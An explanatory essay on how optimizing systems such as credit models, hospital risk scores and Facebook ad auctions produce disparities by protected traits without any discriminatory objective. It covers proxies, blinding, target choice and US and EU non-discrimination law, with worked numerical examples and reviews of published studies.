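# Discrimination by optimizing systems without a discriminatory objective, and who is responsible for it

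## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination that occurs when an organisation uses a computer system to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Banks use such systems to grant credit and set interest rates, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An organisation can use software to disadvantage a group on purpose, but much of the legal and philosophical difficulty lies in cases where no one had that purpose.

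Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its engineers build a system that predicts repayment from records of past loans, with race and sex left out. Nobody at the bank wishes to treat Black applicants or women worse. A year later an auditor finds that the bank has refused Black applicants far more often than white ones. Withholding a trait from the system, called *blinding*, often fails to prevent this, because other facts about a person can provide much the same information.

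Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a similar real case in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning. Amazon used data to choose the neighbourhoods in which it would offer free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found many US cities in which the chosen neighbourhoods covered over double the share of the white population that they covered of the Black population. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how the system worked or whether it used machine learning, but a machine learning system could plausibly have chosen the same neighbourhoods.

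### How an optimizing system reaches a decision

In machine learning, engineers have a computer derive the rules for a decision from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates this with a spam filter in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe. People label many e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which characteristics correlate with the spam label, such as the phrase "magic weight loss pill" or a particular sending address. These correlations make up the *model*, which the filter applies to each new message.

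The *target* is the measurable outcome that the model predicts, which for the bank is repayment. The *features* are the information about each applicant that the model uses, such as income, length of employment, earlier debts and perhaps a postal code. A *proxy* is a feature or combination of features that stands in for a trait such as race, though people disagree about what "standing in" requires. Repayment is easy to record, but other targets are harder, and someone has to choose them. An employer that wants "good" employees must decide whether that means those who sell the most or those who never arrive late.

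*Training* fits the model to past examples. The computer predicts what each past borrower will do and compares the prediction with what happened. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the gap between the two *loss*. The computer then adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the total loss, and repeats the cycle many times. The *objective* is the quantity a system's builders want to minimize or maximize. In training it is usually a measure of prediction error, while for the bank as a business it is profit.

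The same textbook's chapter on *Classification* puts this formally. Write X for a person's features, Y for the target (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the model's guess. A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) measures how bad it is to guess ŷ when the truth is y, and the best model has the lowest expected loss, E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)], which is an average over the whole population. Two models can have the same average even if one's mistakes fall evenly across groups and the other's fall mostly on a single group. By this measure they are equally good, unless someone adds a term that counts the difference.

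The model's output is usually a score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which estimates the share of people with features x who repay. The *decision threshold* is the score above which the bank lends. A threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors, which is best when both kinds of mistake cost the same, but for a lender they rarely do. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $9,000, lending to someone who repays with probability p earns 1,000p − 9,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is greater than 0.9. The model estimates p, and the bank's managers choose the threshold.

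Human decision-makers rarely pursue accuracy this far. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, as the *Introduction* notes, but judges are reluctant to give this weight in sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable. An objective that includes only prediction error leaves out moral considerations such as culpability.

### Two senses of "discriminate"

In an old and broad sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart and treat them differently. A spam filter discriminates between messages, and the bank's system is meant to discriminate between applicants who will repay and those who will not. In the sense more familiar from politics, to discriminate is to wrong someone. Philosophers call the first concept of discrimination descriptive and the second moralized.

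The English word "discrimination" has drifted from a descriptive sense towards a moralized one. *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) traces the adjectives writers have put before the noun. In the first half of the nineteenth century these were mostly approving, and in 1846 an American reviewer praised a summary of a preacher's qualities for its "nice discrimination". From the 1860s writers began to speak of "unjust" and "unfair" discrimination. By the 1930s they were dropping those adjectives, which the researchers attribute to the noun having absorbed the disapproval.

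Philosophers still use the descriptive concept. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination*, the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a generic definition, on which something is discriminatory against a person if and only if it disadvantages that person because of some trait he or she has. This definition doesn't imply that discrimination is wrong. Andrew Altman's earlier entry of the same title also requires the trait to mark out a socially salient group, one whose membership structures how people deal with each other in important parts of life. Race and religion qualify in any modern society, but the length of a person's toenails does not. Altman reaches the moralized concept by adding "wrongfully" to the account of how the disadvantage comes about.

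Arguments about algorithms go wrong when they mix the two senses of "discrimination". "Discrimination is wrong" is a tautology if the word means wrongful treatment, but otherwise it needs defending. An engineer who agrees that a model discriminates between good and bad risks has conceded nothing about its fairness. If a critic finds unequal approval rates and calls them discrimination in the moralized sense without further argument, the critic has assumed what is in dispute. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) avoids this problem by using "discrimination" only for objectionable or illegal cases and "differentiation" for neutral ones.

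"Disparity" is a useful, neutral word for a difference in outcomes between groups. "Bias" is less useful because, to a statistician, it means a consistent error in one direction, which may have nothing to do with social groups. For example, a retailer's predicted delivery times are biased in this sense if they are always a few hours too early.

### Protected characteristics and two kinds of law

Non-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, called *protected characteristics*, rather than unequal treatment in general. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. United States law protects several of the same traits, including race, sex, religion and disability. Each trait needs its own definition. According to the UK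 Act's explanatory notes, race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, and belief includes humanism but not loyalty to a football team.

The British list is closed, but some others are open, such as Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which names a dozen or so grounds and ends with "or other status". The difference matters because a model can sort people by traits that no legislator thought of. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives browser type and house number as examples. A company that treated customers differently by such traits could escape non-discrimination law, though the practice might still be unfair, for instance by reinforcing social inequality.

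Whether discrimination is unlawful also depends on the setting. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) breaks unlawful discrimination under the British Act into three elements: a protected context, a protected characteristic and prohibited conduct. Marriage, for example, is a protected characteristic, but the Act does not protect it when someone is seeking a service such as a loan.

Discrimination law prohibits two main kinds of conduct. One part of the law concerns the reasons or grounds for treating a person worse. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Your rights under the Equality Act 2010* gives the example of an employer who does not tell an older worker about a promotion because he believes that people's memories get worse with age. The other part concerns the effects of a rule that looks neutral. Sangiuliano imagines an employer who fires everyone shorter than five feet ten, and so fires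 many more women than men without considering anyone's sex. American and European lawyers use different names for the two kinds.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law about reasons or grounds | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Law about effects | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
| Main defence for unequal effects | Business necessity (in employment) | Objective justification |

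The pairs are not exact equivalents, and they differ most on intention. US disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, so most real instances of algorithmic discrimination would fall outside it, according to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). The paper also says that EU direct discrimination could cover many of them, because that test depends on the grounds of the decision. Neither system requires proof of intent for the effects of a neutral rule.

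When a claimant does not have to prove intent, the organisation may have to justify its practice. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which deals with racial and ethnic origin, defines indirect discrimination as "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American employers can defend a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

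The division rests on an ambiguity in the words "because of", which can refer to a consideration that guided someone's decision or to a fact that explains an outcome without having guided anyone. The older worker missed the promotion because of his age in the first sense, since the employer had his age in mind. A woman who loses her job under the height rule loses it because of her sex only in the second sense, since women are on average shorter than men. Some philosophers conclude that indirect discrimination is a different wrong that shares only the name, and Altman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that using one name for both seems to depend on the ambiguity.

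Discrimination by a trained model is hard to classify as direct or indirect. Unlike a crude height rule, the model may track a protected characteristic very closely through other features, even if no one had that characteristic in mind. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination therefore belong to a third category.

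### Why a disparity does not settle the matter

Machine learning researchers have often defined discrimination as a difference between groups on some computable metric, as *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) observes. Such a definition gives engineers something to measure, but it matches neither kind of law.

If the bank approves 60 per cent of its white applicants and 45 per cent of its Black applicants, the fifteen-point gap could have several causes. It could be chance if there were few applicants. It could reflect differences in income or existing debt that are relevant to repayment, and these may themselves result from earlier discrimination in schools, housing or work. It could also come from faulty records of who repaid, or from a feature that predicts repayment poorly but correlates strongly with race. A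 fair judgement of the bank would depend on which of these produced the gap.

The *Introduction* recommends asking whether any given disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. If Amazon's delivery system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit, people in even-numbered ZIP codes would have lost the same service, but there would have been no similar outcry. The racial gap is more serious because American cities have a history of prejudice and segregation, which unequal service might help prolong. Answering both questions requires moral and historical argument as well as statistics.

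A disparity counts as evidence, and a claim about effects starts with one. The Council of the European Union expressly allows national rules that let claimants establish indirect discrimination with statistics. But an organisation can also discriminate when its totals are equal. An employer who fires a woman because she is a woman discriminates against her even if the workplace employs only women and there is no man's treatment to compare with hers.

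### Three questions in one

Asking who is responsible when a system discriminates without a discriminatory objective involves several questions. One, which data and mathematics can settle, is whether a system with an ordinary commercial objective and no access to data on race or sex produces worse outcomes for a protected group, and by what mechanism.

People can accept every figure in an audit and still disagree about whether the result is discrimination, because that depends on which concept or legal test they apply. A lender, for example, could pass the American test of intention but fail a test of effects.

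Even if the answer to both questions is yes, it remains open who is responsible. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a phrase like "effects of AI" makes a system sound like an entity acting on its own, when an organisation decided to use it for the task. That organisation, the *deployer*, rarely made all the relevant choices. It may have bought the system from a *vendor*, and a *developer* may have fixed the target and the features long before the sale, when some of the consequences were not yet visible. The deployer itself includes managers, lawyers and technical staff, and perhaps a loan officer who follows the score partly to bear less personal responsibility.

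## How an optimizer recovers a characteristic it was never given

A model can treat people differently by race or sex without having either as an input. For this to happen, the trait must help predict the target even after the model has accounted for its inputs, and those inputs must carry some information about who has the trait. Nobody has to tell the model to look for the trait, because training it to reduce prediction error is enough.

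### The arithmetic of a withheld trait

Let X and Y stand for features and repayment, as before, and let a stand for a person's group, which the bank withholds from the model. Under the usual loss functions, the best possible prediction is E[Y | X], the share of people with the same features who repay. It breaks down by group:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) · E[Y | X, a]

Here P(a | X) is the share of people with features X who belong to group a, and E[Y | X, a] is the share of those people who repay. The equation holds for any population. During training, the computer only fits the left-hand side to past loans; it never calculates the right-hand side and has no variable for the group. But because the two sides are equal, a well-fitted model gives the same scores as a clerk who estimates each applicant's likely group from the file and weights the groups' repayment rates accordingly.

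Group membership doesn't affect the best prediction of repayment if people with the same features repay at the same rate in every group. But if their rates differ by group, any feature that changes the odds of belonging to a group can also change the best prediction.

Suppose a lender knows only which of two districts an applicant lives in. North has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, while South has 200 from A and 800 from B. In either district, members of A repay 90 per cent of the time and members of B 80 per cent. The predicted repayment rate is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 per cent in North and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82 per cent in South. District predicts repayment only because it predicts group, and moving house would not change anyone's chance of repaying.

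If a repaid loan earns $15 and a default loses $85, the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 85 per cent. It therefore lends to everyone in North and no one in South, approving 82 per cent of group A and 11 per cent of group B.

The ten-point difference between the groups is only statistical. Members of B might have less family money to fall back on in a bad month, for example, and the lender has no record of that.

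### Two explanations for the same decisions

This is the group version of the example. In the district version, everyone in North repays at 89 per cent and everyone in South at 82 per cent, whatever their group, perhaps because a large employer in South has been cutting jobs.

| Repayment rate | Group version | District version |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in North | 90% | 89% |
| Group B in North | 80% | 89% |
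| Group A in South | 90% | 82% |
| Group B in South | 80% | 82% |
| Everyone in North | 89% | 89% |
| Everyone in South | 82% | 82% |

The lender sees only the last two rows, which are the same in both versions, so it would train the same model, make the same decisions and produce the same disparity. But where someone lives predicts repayment within each group only in the district version.

An auditor can tell the versions apart only with data that include group labels. With labels, the auditor can compare members of A and B who live in the same district and will find a ten-point gap in one version and no gap in the other. Without labels, neither more loan records nor a census of each district's make-up would help, because both would be the same in either version.

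Auditors often lack these labels. US law bars lenders from collecting race for most loans other than mortgages, so auditors commonly estimate it from names and addresses. Suppose an auditor in this example labelled everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. The labels would be right for 85 per cent of people, but the auditor would find a gap of seven points in both versions and could not compare the groups within a district. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a related problem in statistical audits of lending. Each guessed group is a mixture of the real ones, which shrinks estimated disparities towards the majority group even when most of the guesses are correct. The paper recommends treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

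### What blinding changes

In the group version, a lender that added the trait to its model would predict 90 per cent for every member of A and 80 per cent for every member of B. It would then lend to all of A and none of B.

| Information the lender uses (group version) | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $1,000 |
| District | 82% | 11% | $4,000 |
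| Group | 100% | 0% | $5,500 |

Blinding therefore reduces the gap in approvals from 100 points to 71 without removing it. It also changes who is affected by mistakes. The 200 members of A who live in South lose their loans despite repaying at 90 per cent, while the 100 members of B in North get loans despite repaying at 80 per cent. In the district version, adding the trait would change nothing.

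*Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone, 2019) argues that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect people effectively, because other information will act as a proxy. The example supports a more limited claim, that withholding this information partially protects a disadvantaged group, but protects it less as the remaining features reveal more about group membership.

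Leaving out the characteristic can also harm a disadvantaged group, if its members are better risks than their other features suggest. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. They had every feature the platform used but not its risk scores, so they trained their own model without race or gender. This blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The blind model in the group version also underestimates risk for members of B, predicting repayment rates of 89 or 82 per cent for people who repay at 80 per cent.

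Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors. In a simulation, the change lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised it by 1.5 points for women. Withholding the two traits had favoured Black applicants and disadvantaged women. The platform could not adopt the corrected model because US fair lending law forbids using either trait.

The blind model was almost as accurate overall as the other, with an AUC of 0.665 compared with 0.667. The AUC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have had little reason to notice the errors. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because the audit had to infer race and gender from names and other data. The cause is also unclear, though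 Coots and colleagues mention that the platform's data may miss, for example, informal financial support from friends and family.

### Redundant encoding

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, use the term *redundant encoding* for cases in which information about group membership has been withheld but is also contained in other data. They point out that the best criteria for predicting who will excel at a job may also sort applicants by protected group. An employer may then be unable to discard the information about group without also discarding information about how well applicants would do the job.

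Sometimes an optimizer can recover a characteristic from a single feature. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a first name on a résumé, which often reveals gender. Its other example is a person's browsing history, where the information comes from many visits combined.

Many weak clues can together reveal which group a person belongs to. Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally large, and 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B have some feature, such as a subscription to a certain magazine. Someone with the subscription has a 60 per cent probability of belonging to A, so the subscription alone is weak evidence. Now suppose there are 100 such features, which occur independently of each other within each group. A typical member of A has 60 of them and lacks 40. Each feature present multiplies the odds of belonging to A by 1.5, and each one absent divides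 them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If everyone who subscribes to the magazine also has the other 99 features, those 99 add no information. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) note in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that the standard textbook argument assumes independence, and that few researchers had checked this assumption on large, real datasets.

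### Why banning the obvious proxies may not help

A bank might respond by removing district as well as group. In the group version, it would then have no information and would lend to everyone, because the overall repayment rate of 85.5 per cent is just above the break-even point. The disparity would disappear, but expected profit would fall from $4,000 to $1,000.

Any feature that substitutes for district can recover some of that money. Suppose the bank's data include each applicant's mobile network, and that 90 per cent of people in North use one network while 90 per cent of people in South use another. Within each district, both groups use the networks at the same rates. Customers of the northern network repay at 88.3 per cent and those of the southern one at 82.7 per cent. The bank would lend only to customers of the northern network, bringing its expected profit to $3,300. It would approve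 75 per cent of A and 19 per cent of B. Few people would think of a mobile network as a proxy for group membership.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, make this argument in general terms. They call a trait *directly predictive* if the system has no neutral data that capture the trait's predictive power more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is a clear case, because practically everyone with enough repeats of a certain sequence in that gene will develop the disease. If the law stops an insurer from using the genetic test, its model can use family medical history. If the law also bans family history, visits to a support group's website may still predict claims.

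Human underwriters usually start with some idea of why a feature might matter, so a regulator can guess which proxies they would try. A machine learning system tests large numbers of features and combinations without any theory of why they work. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that banning the most intuitive proxies for a directly predictive trait leads models to use less intuitive ones, and that more data will make models better at doing so. In their example, the proxies for genetic information include television viewing, spending habits and location data.

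Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* applies similar reasoning to race. In a racially unequal society, features such as zip code, education and arrest history correlate with race and also predict the outcomes that lenders, employers and courts care about. An algorithm built to optimize prediction will therefore exploit them. It is harder to say beforehand which features it will exploit, and Cofone thinks it may be impossible to predict whether a given algorithm will find a proxy at all.

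### When recovery does not occur

The formula also shows when recovering a trait would not improve a model's predictions. One such case is when the features carry no information about the trait. If North and South had the same mix of groups, both districts in the group version would repay at 85.5 per cent, and knowing an applicant's district would not help the lender predict repayment.

Recovering a trait also doesn't help a model if the trait adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the other features. The trait may be unrelated to the target, or the features may already measure whatever links the two. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job at which tall people do better and an employer who has no record of applicants' heights. Men are taller on average, so knowing an applicant's sex would help to predict performance. If the model isn't given applicants' sex, it might use their Netflix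 viewing as a substitute. Once the employer adds height to the data, viewing habits no longer help to predict performance.

More data can make recovery less likely as well as more likely. Car insurers have used sex to predict claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. Devices that record sudden stops measure it more directly, and as insurers adopt them, sex and its proxies may add less to their predictions.

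A disparity can remain even then. Selecting by height still favours men, as in Sangiuliano's example, and the lender in the district version still refuses most of group B.

Real traits seldom fit just one of these cases. Women live longer than men partly because of differences in smoking and other habits that an insurer could measure, partly because of biology, and perhaps partly because of social factors that are hard to record. Proxies for sex could improve a life insurer's predictions for all of these reasons at once. Prince and Schwarcz accept that it is immensely difficult to identify when a particular system is using proxies in this way.

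The formula describes the best possible prediction, and actual models fall short of it. A lender with few past loans or a very simple model may miss a pattern that a larger system would find. Developers can also train a model to rely less on such patterns.

### How much ordinary data reveal

Whether another proxy remains depends on the data. Researchers usually test for one by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the features left after blinding, and the results vary widely.

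Language models can often infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They asked 18 language models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender, and scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false identifications. The scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

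The researchers then tested one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, with different amounts of this information. Languages alone identified ethnicity almost perfectly but revealed nothing about gender (a score of 0.47). The gender score rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, to 0.86 when they also added volunteering, and to 0.98 when they added hobbies as well, so several weak clues combined into a strong one. These scores probably overstate what real résumés reveal, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details. Thirty-two human volunteers also identified the applicants almost perfectly when shown all the clues.

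A model can infer a trait without acting on it. When the 18 models compared each variant with the same résumé without the added details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. That gap could matter to applicants, but it is far smaller than the F1 scores alone might suggest.

Software can even add the trait to a document. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from the same 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 German and Turkish names. The researchers then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple model using only word frequencies could still reliably separate the men's résumés from the women's, though it found much weaker signs of ethnicity. The men and women had identical profiles, so the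 difference came from the language models, which used slightly different neutral words depending on the name.

Financial records can reveal much less. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the other features in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, including age and marital status. Their best AUC was 0.65, which is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect prediction (1.0), though they describe this kind of data as allowing models to reconstruct gender "with high fidelity". Their credit models also produced nearly equal results for men and women on standard fairness measures. The data contain some information about gender, but the study is weak evidence that blinding fails badly in credit scoring.

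In the largest of these tests, Cheng and colleagues used American health records to predict race and ethnicity for more than five million patients who had reported their own. Names and addresses alone gave an AUC of 0.983. Adding more than 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses, raised it only to 0.985. When each racial group had equal weight, so that the white majority did not dominate the result, adding the other features raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.907. Those features together never did as well as names and addresses alone. Many of them overlapped, contrary to the independence assumption in the textbook argument, so each new one added little.

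This result weakens the idea that any sufficiently large dataset will reveal a person's race. Other studies that Cheng and colleagues review show that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Models have identified patients' race from X-ray images with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, but could not do so reliably from ultrasound images of the heart. From clinical notes, models told Black and white patients apart with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not identify race from the same notes. In mortgage data from Boston, the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than ZIP codes did. These findings support Prince and Schwarcz's point that a list of the proxies that seem obvious to people can miss the most informative features.

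An average can also hide how much a feature reveals about a few people. *Mutual information*, a common measure of association, measures how much one variable reveals about another on average across a dataset. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) examined a widely used set of US census records that lists each person's country of birth. By mutual information, being born in the United States was more strongly associated with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being born in China, India or Vietnam was. Few people in the data were born in those three countries, so they had little effect on the average, even though their country of birth is a strong indicator of their race. The paper's own test, which looks at individual values of a feature, flagged all three countries. It also flagged "Husband" and "Wife" as proxies for sex.

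Even with an accurate measurement, a developer still has to decide which features to remove. Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that accurate decisions often require information that correlates with a protected trait. He sees no obvious way to determine how strong the correlation must be to be worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it despite a strong correlation.

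## Disparities that come from the target, the costs or the training text

Removing proxies helps only when a disparity comes from what a model's features reveal about a protected characteristic. Some of the best-documented disparities came instead from the outcome a developer chose to predict, the price of reaching different people, or the text a model was trained on.

### A target that measures the wrong thing

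Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial system works, but this team had the software's features, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

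The software used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its features included age, sex, diagnoses and past costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

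Both findings hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even if they have insurance. Black patients may also have less trust in the health system, and some doctors may treat them differently.

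Scores R are equally *calibrated* for the two groups, with respect to an outcome Y, if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], so that a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in both. The hospital's scores roughly met this condition when Y was cost, but not when Y was health. In the group version of the earlier lending example, adding group membership corrected the lender's scores. But in the hospital, knowing a patient's race as well as the score would have added almost nothing to the prediction of cost, and even a more accurate score would still have predicted spending rather than health.

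The software's objective was to predict costs accurately, and the disparity arose because its developer used cost as a proxy for medical need. That choice was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Cost was also relevant because the programmes exist partly to save money.

To estimate how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

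They also trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second figure is well below the simulated one, but the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model can predict perfectly. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model.

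Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The researchers later retrained the algorithm on patients' health data instead of insurance claims and cut the measured bias by 84 per cent, PBS reported in 2019. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services extended its non-discrimination rules to software that supports decisions about patient care. Swisher describes the extension as a response to the spending problem but notes that the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly.

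Researchers have also used the case to develop ways of spotting a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and the paper reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased one.

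### How an auction skews an audience

An advertiser can ask to reach men and women equally and still reach mostly men. When someone opens Facebook, the company runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through optimization* that Facebook ranks the ads by "total value", which combines the bid with estimates of how likely people are to respond and how relevant the ad is to that user, so the highest bid does not always win.

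Suppose a careers website offers 20 cents a click, and Facebook's software predicts that 2 per cent of both men and women will click. Showing the ad once is worth 0.4 cents. If retailers will pay 0.5 cents to reach a woman, and nobody else will pay more than 0.3 cents to reach a man, the careers ad wins only the auctions for men.

Differences in predicted click rates can have the same effect. Suppose rival advertisers will pay 0.3 cents to reach anyone, but the software predicts that 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click on the careers ad. Showing the ad to a man is worth 0.6 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 0.2 cents, so again only men see it.

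Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a case that seems to fit the price explanation. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The website ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. It offered at most 20 cents a click at first, and later up to 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

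Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men were shown the ad 45 per cent more often. Women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it than men (0.167 per cent compared with 0.131 per cent), so it is unlikely that the software had learned to avoid women because they ignored the ad. Lambrecht and Tucker also found no sign that too few women were using Facebook. The gap was not related to national measures of women's education, employment or general inequality.

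They concluded that women saw the ad less often because they cost more to reach. In separate data on advertising prices, the premium for women was especially large at the ages where the gap between how often men and women saw the ad was widest. Data from an online retailer suggested that women cost more because they were more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an ad. Similar campaigns on three other advertising platforms also reached more men than women.

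The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Lambrecht and Tucker did not vary prices. Ali and colleagues came closer to a direct test by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 per cent male for ads with very low budgets and less than 45 per cent male for those with high budgets. An advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for expensive users, who on Facebook were more often women.

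On this account, the auction maximized value for advertisers and the platform, and the disparity came from other companies' bids. A retailer trying to sell household goods can reduce the number of women who hear about science careers without knowing that the careers ad exists. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the platform's code would not have warned a regulator, because it would probably have shown only an algorithm that minimizes advertising costs. The website could not easily correct the imbalance either. When the researchers tried to run a separate campaign for women, the platform rejected it, saying that US law forbids aiming a job ad at only one sex.

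Ali and colleagues also found that an ad's content can skew its audience. They ran one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, with the same budget and no targeting by sex. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75 per cent male, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 per cent female. When they swapped the ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

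To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Among US users, faint pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects had an audience that was about 60 per cent male, compared with about 45 per cent for feminine ones. Users could not tell the pictures apart, so their responses could not explain the difference. Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

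The same thing happened with job ads. Ali and colleagues ran ads for eleven kinds of work at the same time, targeting the same audience and using five photographs for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot account for these differences, because all the ads faced the same competition. Audiences for housing ads varied less, but some were 72 per cent Black and others 51 per cent.

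These figures show who saw a particular set of ads, not who applied for the jobs or homes. The figures for race are less exact than those for sex because Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience. The researchers instead chose white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, then inferred race from where Facebook delivered the ads. About a tenth of deliveries were outside those areas.

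Users and advertisers often want the system to predict interest. In the same experiments, the audience reached by an ad for country music albums was 80 per cent white, while the audience for a hip-hop ad was 13 per cent white. Few people would object to that difference, but someone who never sees a job ad loses a chance to apply, and the advertiser may have wanted a wide range of applicants. Korolova told The Intercept (2021), in an interview about a later audit, that Facebook may be overruling such advertisers in favour of its own long-term business interests.

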